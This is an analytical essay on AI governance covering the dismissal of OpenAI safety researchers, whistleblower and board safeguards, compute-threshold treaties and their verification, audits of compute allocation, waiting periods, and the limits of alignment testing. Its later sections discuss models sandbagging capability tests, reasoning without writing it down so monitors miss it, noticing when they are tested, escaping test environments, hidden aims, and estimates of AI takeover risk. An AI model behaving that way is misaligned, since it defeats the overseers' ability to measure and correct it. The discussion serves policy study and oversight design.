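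OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the design of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account in Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher. Developers guard these designs closely, and Anthropic withholds its own even from METR's embedded team, so a company could have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who leaked them.

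The researchers deny leaking anything. They say they received no written explanation, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that each heard a different reason:

- Korbak heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
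- Wang heard that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had twice asked for its removal, and that she had reported her mistake within minutes.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Global News, 2026) reports that all three had been pressing the company on safety, and that Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI had let them criticise it in public, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI simply wanted to silence critics, it could have acted sooner.

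The dismissals may discourage dissent whether or not they were retaliation. OpenAI would have good reason to deny retaliation either way, so the remaining staff can learn very little from its denial. They do know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs. Employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably be very cautious, and may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed. Clear written rules on this would help, and OpenAI could issue them without admitting that it had done anything wrong.

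Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

### Committees, officers and whistleblowers

Companies and legislators have tried to protect safety decisions from short-term pressure in several ways. One is a board committee, which can hear bad news without going through the managers responsible for a launch. But its independence depends on who sits on it. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when the company created it in May 2024. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI gave it an independent chair. The three dismissed researchers addressed their open letter partly to this committee,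 which suggests they thought it might listen, or at least that it ought to.

Safety officers know more than directors, but executives can reorganise their jobs. OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed dangerous capabilities, days after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by CTech. The staff may have continued similar work in other teams, but they would then report to different managers, and no single team would clearly be responsible for saying that a model was too dangerous.

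Legal protection for whistleblowers helps most when an employee knows of a clear violation and reports it to an official. California's law covers some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. It might not cover someone who, like Korbak, got into trouble for talking to an outside evaluator. Even a protected employee may find it hard to get another job in an industry with so few employers.

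Money could make up for some of that risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar share of California's maximum $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which could easily be less than the value of the stock an engineer would give up by leaving. Higher fines would therefore make employees more willing to report and companies more careful.

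### Unusual owners and ordinary shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. This legal status protects directors who choose to accept lower profits but does little to compel them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. People whom an AI model might harm cannot sue on those grounds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further by giving a group without shares a say in choosing directors.

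OpenAI's history shows how such powers can fail. Until its restructuring in 2025, a non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17, 2023, that board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had full legal authority but lost because the company could not function without its staff. Many employees also had shares to sell at a price that depended on the company's success. The board had not dismissed Altman over a particular safety decision, so this wasn't a direct test of whether it could stop a dangerous model.

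A stock market listing may increase the pressure for quick results. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed companies. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, maintenance and advertising to meet an earnings target. Safety work is an easy target for such cuts because they save money this quarter, while any harm may take years to appear, if it appears at all.

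Listing on a stock exchange also has some benefits. A listed developer has to describe its risks to investors, as Anthropic did in October, and an employee who knew the description was false might qualify for a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting it. But securities law protects investors rather than the public, so a company could comply by honestly telling investors that it had chosen to take a dangerous risk.

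### Is will anything more than incentives?

An economist might say that organisational will is just a name for incentives inside a company. Much of the evidence fits this view. The manager in the opening example skips the safeguard because of a bonus, and Brundage blamed corner-cutting on misaligned interests. If so, companies could change how people behave by changing how they pay them. But withholding the manager's $200,000 bonus until the model had run safely for two years would hardly help, because a 1% chance of losing $200,000 is an expected loss of only $2,000. Removing the link between the bonus and the launch date would work much better. The manager would then lose nothing by waiting, so even the $20,000 benefit of avoiding an accident would be reason enough to use the safeguard.

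Incentives don't explain everything, though. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied misjudged the danger even though losing a shuttle would be a disaster for all of them. Better pay would not have corrected their belief that the damage was acceptable. A reviewer who had taken no part in the earlier decisions and compared each case with the original design might have corrected it.

Leaders' values also seem to matter somewhat. DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, for example, did not follow any sudden change in its financial interests. Anthropic and xAI compete for some of the same customers under the same American laws, yet they received very different safety grades. Their markets and finances also differ, so values may account for only part of the gap. Leaders have the most freedom to act on their values when their company has money and a comfortable lead, and they may lose that freedom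 just as the risks increase.

Legislators can influence a company's incentives and require independent reviewers, but they can't require its leaders to care. Amodei believes that developers' choices largely determine how dangerous AI will be, but he also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution. A rule that works only under well-meaning leaders could stop working when the chief executive changes.

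## What existing technology can and cannot check

A law can require things that outsiders are able to check, but it can't make a chief executive care about safety. Two technical problems limit how much such requirements achieve. The first is how outsiders can tell whether a developer or a state is keeping a rule, and the second is knowing what rule would make advanced AI safe. Progress on one may bring no progress on the other.

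### Which agreements states can verify

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, studied how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on AI. Their report, which came out of Oxford in July 2025, makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
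- Better algorithms may quickly raise what a model can do with a given amount of computation.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Any method that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The table gives their judgments on examples from five types of agreement.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
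|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Supplying AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
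| Regulate | Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

An agreement to pool resources in a joint institution is the easiest kind to verify because members can see what the institution does with their contributions. But none of the agreements that states could verify in 2025 would do much to slow AI development.

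Rules on what data centres may compute would slow AI development, but compliance with them is much harder to verify. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are calculating. A state that wanted to prove its compliance would have to let a rival look inside, and the rival might learn military or commercial secrets.

Harack and colleagues propose installing single-purpose verification devices in each data centre. A separate data centre, which both sides had inspected, would run the checks without revealing either side's secrets to the other. They think this could work within a few years, without speculative advances in technology, if governments make a serious effort. Weapons would still be difficult to check, because they move around and no army wants a rival to examine their software.

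Better equipment can also change what states are willing to sign. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles.

### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more optimistic about existing tools. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Both limits are far below what frontier models use. The treaty would prohibit training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

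Governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

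Suppose an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its rated speed. Sixteen of them, the limit for an unmonitored group, would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so one such group is little threat to the ban. But it would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so its owner could ignore the approval rule with little risk of getting caught. And if developers can spread training across sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, 16 such groups working together could reach 10^24 in three months.

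Better algorithms are a more serious threat to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need only 10^24 in about four years, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

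The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because ideas worked out at home are harder to track than chips, which have locations and serial numbers.

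Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, though they accept that new methods of development could undermine it. Scher also contributed to the Oxford document, which concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data centres. The two conclusions seem to conflict mostly because the documents set different requirements for verification. Harack and colleagues want a method that protects each side's secrets, while under the treaty states would accept that inspectors may leak some. States could therefore probably enforce a crude limit today if they let inspectors stay beside the chips, but they can't yet enforce a precise limit while keeping their secrets.

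### Does AI leave a signature?

Koonin doubts that even a blunt limit would work, because AI development leaves little to detect. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and rare materials, and inspectors can find traces of both. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but their makers still have to order DNA, test the weapon on animals or people, and perhaps vaccinate their own population. Koonin argues that AI development has no comparable signs, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and a person with a credit card and a cloud account can train one.

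Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. With 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would take about 1,600 H100 chips 90 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost nearly $9 million. The cloud company would know that a customer had booked 1,600 chips for three months, and a law could require it to ask why.

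The next table applies the same assumptions to runs of different sizes. It uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 per chip and an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 26,000 | $800 million | 36 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | $80 million | 3.6 megawatts |
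| 10^24 | 260 | $8 million | 0.36 megawatts |

A site the size of the one in the top row uses roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, so a government could find it from power records or satellite images. The site in the bottom row would fit in one room and use about as much power as a large supermarket. Koonin's argument is therefore too strong for the largest training runs but about right for small ones.

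Koonin is also right that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and they deal with it by going inside. AI inspectors would have to do the same, so verification depends on whether companies and states will admit them. A government can compel access within its own country, so Koonin's doubts are strongest when the data centre is in a rival state, which can refuse.

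Inspectors also have to act before training finishes. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early, because controlling every computer that might run such a model would be much more intrusive than controlling the few sites that could train one.

### Capable models below the threshold

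A compute threshold is useful only if dangerous models need more computation than harmless ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. They included some of the most capable models of the year. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers all stages of training. A commenter replied there that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

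The California and New York laws apply to a developer once it has trained a single model using more than 10^26 operations, so they probably cover the largest developers. But any duty that applies only to models above that threshold would miss many capable ones.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might cover more of its own models than of theirs. The change would not be a lasting solution, because if the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress.

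The disclosure weakens the MIRI treaty less, because the treaty's ban starts at a hundredth of the American threshold. It is a bigger problem for plans that would publish AI research openly. backslashN notes that Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, treats publication as safe because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit the results. If a frontier model needs only 10^25 operations, 2,600 chips are enough, and many more organisations could own that many without a government noticing.

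OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss to set limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Each developer would agree not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data OpenAI published but objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later.

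OpenAI's models show how much this matters. The table's figures come from IT之家. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers could also respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

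Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a qualified agency to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed specific levels. Testing capability measures danger more directly than counting operations does, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might deliberately underperform without such training.

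The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests two ways to catch a model that performs below its ability on tests. Auditors could give the model some extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. AI systems could also search the developer's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform, but this would catch only deliberate cheating by the developer.

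### Auditing a company's computers

The AI Futures Project also proposes rules for American companies that don't depend on the size of any one training run. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which developers could use their computers only to serve customers. A milder rule would require each developer to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The project thinks the government could impose such rules today with almost no preparation.

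These rules partly use self-interest. A developer would still earn revenue from most of its computers by serving customers. The publication rule also reduces the relabelling problem that Arbel's tax credit faces. A developer that used its safety allocation for ordinary development would have to publish the results, so it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

But a developer might keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The proposal would therefore let companies keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The safety allocation would start at only 5%, to limit the loss if companies misused all of it, and would rise once the rules worked.

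To check the allocations, auditors would need wide access inside each company, more than Apollo has at OpenAI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, which type of chip it used and for how long, and what code or data it involved. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company claimed did nothing to improve capabilities. A third-party auditor would check all of this.

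Sampling of this kind can catch large violations quickly. Suppose a company has mislabelled 10% of the computing power it reports as unrelated to capabilities. If larger projects are more likely to be sampled, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 sampled projects is mislabelled. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% in one report but 91% over four reports, which take about two months. That is fast enough to support cooperation between fairly patient rivals, as long as the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

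Companies could also move the forbidden work elsewhere. A developer might pay another company to generate training data, or train its next model on customers' conversations with its current one. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Auditors would then have to examine what each new model is trained on as well as how the company uses its chips.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error matters more when the permitted share is small. A company allowed to use 20% for capabilities might actually use 26%, still far below the 66% used by the unrestricted company in their example, but one allowed only 5% might use 11%, more than twice its limit.

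Dean and Larsen would also make false reports costly. Companies could start by including the reports in their safety frameworks under California's SB 53, though the law's fines are small. Dean and Larsen would prefer to move the reports into financial disclosures, where a false statement can expose the company to serious liability, so directors would have a reason to check the figures themselves.

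Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI systems, and how well it oversees those systems. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Evaluators with access can therefore already estimate a developer's pace, though a government would have to decide what pace to allow.

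The same rules would be harder to apply between countries. The United States can choose auditors for its own companies, but China would have to accept them too. A company is unlikely to open up its own chips to defeat monitoring software, but a state might. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to first develop equipment that is harder to defeat, including devices that measure the data passing between chips and modifications that let chips run models but not train them. Without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips, which would be easy to verify but extremely expensive.

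### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how developers use a model after training it. For the first 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable new model to help build later frontier models. According to Diario TI, safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to slow the loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

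This rule doesn't depend on how much computation the model needed, so developers could not avoid it by training more efficiently. Logs like those Dean and Larsen describe would show an auditor when staff began to use the new model and for which projects. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a similar rule, thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice.

The exemption for safety work is the main loophole. Tech Trenches objects that under the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted, the company itself decides which work counts as safety. An embedded evaluator could review those decisions, but many projects make a model both safer and more useful, such as research that makes it follow instructions more reliably. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse, or allow safety research only if the company published it.

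Developers could also argue about when a waiting period starts. A company that updates a model every week could say that no single update is "much more capable" than the last. Legislators could close this gap by requiring each update to be compared with the last model that completed its waiting period, but the agency would still need a good measure of capability.

Even perfect compliance might gain less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. If longer waits also gained about two days per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a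 wait of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project's version of the proposal would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

These figures come from modeling something that has never happened, so the comparison between waiting periods is more reliable than any one number. A short wait may still be worthwhile because it would give evaluators time to study a new AI model before its developer relied on it for research, and it would test whether anyone can enforce a waiting period.

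### Keeping a rule that may not be enough

Auditors can confirm how long a company waited or how it used its chips without knowing whether its models are safe. But METR had to consider whether the models were safe when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment).

In a review published in October 2026, METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than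 the published evidence suggested.

Good access helped METR judge the quality of Anthropic's evidence, but a test METR would have needed doesn't exist. Limited capability is reassuring, but less so with each new model.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Kaplan concedes, according to IT之家, that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He still thinks separate monitoring models can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a test environment, if developers improve the monitors as fast as the models being monitored.

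Test scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. On an automated measure of misalignment, Anthropic's larger recent models score better than its smaller ones, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. The larger models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing that they are being tested, and Kaplan says this awareness complicates the result.

Without a dependable test, a rule about risk has to rely on opinion. The AI Futures Project considers an upper limit on risk the best form of regulation if a government could carry it out well. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average. In the project's example, the limit for each company is about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at that limit, the chance of a takeover within a year could reach 30%.

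The paper acknowledges that this limit on risk is high, but proposes it because it estimates that racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of takeover, and that the limit could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. But nobody can show that a company's risk is 1% a month rather than 3%, because a takeover can happen only once. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder, but companies and governments would find it harder to manipulate.

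Compulsory risk reports have a similar weakness. thezvi supports them but can't see how to specify one that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. An auditor can check that the report covers every required subject and that its facts are accurate, but may have to rely on judgement to decide whether its conclusion is right.

### Engineering work and breakthroughs

Some missing tools need engineering work, while others need a scientific breakthrough. A chip monitor, like a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical, needs engineering work. Engineers can build one, ask experts to try to defeat it, and fix the faults the experts find. The work may take longer than expected, but people will be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

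RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers to be out of reach for now. Achieving it is probably an engineering problem too, though a very large one. Expert teams can test a company's security by attacking its systems and reporting how far they got. This security matters for every rule on computing power, because a state that steals a finished model doesn't need to train one.

A test for hidden aims would require a breakthrough. Researchers can try out a test by training a model to have a secret aim and seeing whether the test finds it. But a test that catches planted aims might miss those that arise on their own, especially in a model clever enough to recognise the test. More money might speed up this research, but nobody can say when it will succeed.

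The table sorts some common rules in this way.

| What the rule needs | Rule | How outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Publish a safety framework | Read it |
| Checkable now | Admit outside evaluators | Ask the evaluators what they could see |
| Checkable now | Report serious incidents | Compare reports with what evaluators and whistleblowers know |
| Checkable now, within one country | Spend 70% of computing power on outside customers | Auditors examine the company's logs |
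| Checkable now, apart from disputes over safety work | Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | Auditors examine how staff used the model |
| Checkable now, if states admit inspectors | Train no model with more than 10^24 operations | Inspectors stay at every large group of chips |
| Checkable after engineering work | Limit computing in rival states without exposing secrets | Monitoring devices and a shared data centre |
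| Checkable after engineering work | Protect models from the most capable state hackers | Expert teams try to steal them |
| Dependent on unsolved research | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a set level | Nobody has a reliable way to measure it |
| Dependent on unsolved research | Use no model that has hidden aims | Nobody has a dependable test |

Most of the rules that outsiders can check now concern pace, access and reporting. A government can enforce these rules without knowing how to align an advanced model, which is a strong argument for starting with them. They could also help researchers learn how to align such models. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

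The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, so the United States could slow down alone for only about that long before losing its lead. An international agreement could last for years or decades. Scher and colleagues think the world may need that long, and would lift their treaty's restrictions only after researchers had built a record of solving alignment problems over several years. If they are right, the rules that a single country can enforce today would not provide enough time to finish the research.

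Ball, who proposed private certifiers for AI developers, has suggested that AI itself might supply better tools for checking. Some of this is possible with existing technology. Dean and Larsen already rely partly on AI to sort a company's computing jobs, and an auditor can check a sample of the AI's answers by hand. The AI Futures Project adds that an AI auditor could read confidential records and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. A company might give such an auditor access that it would never give a rival's former employee.

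Relying on AI to invent a test for hidden aims is much riskier, and it no longer meets the condition of using existing technology. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and later ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. A developer would also need a way to tell a good test from one that only looked convincing.
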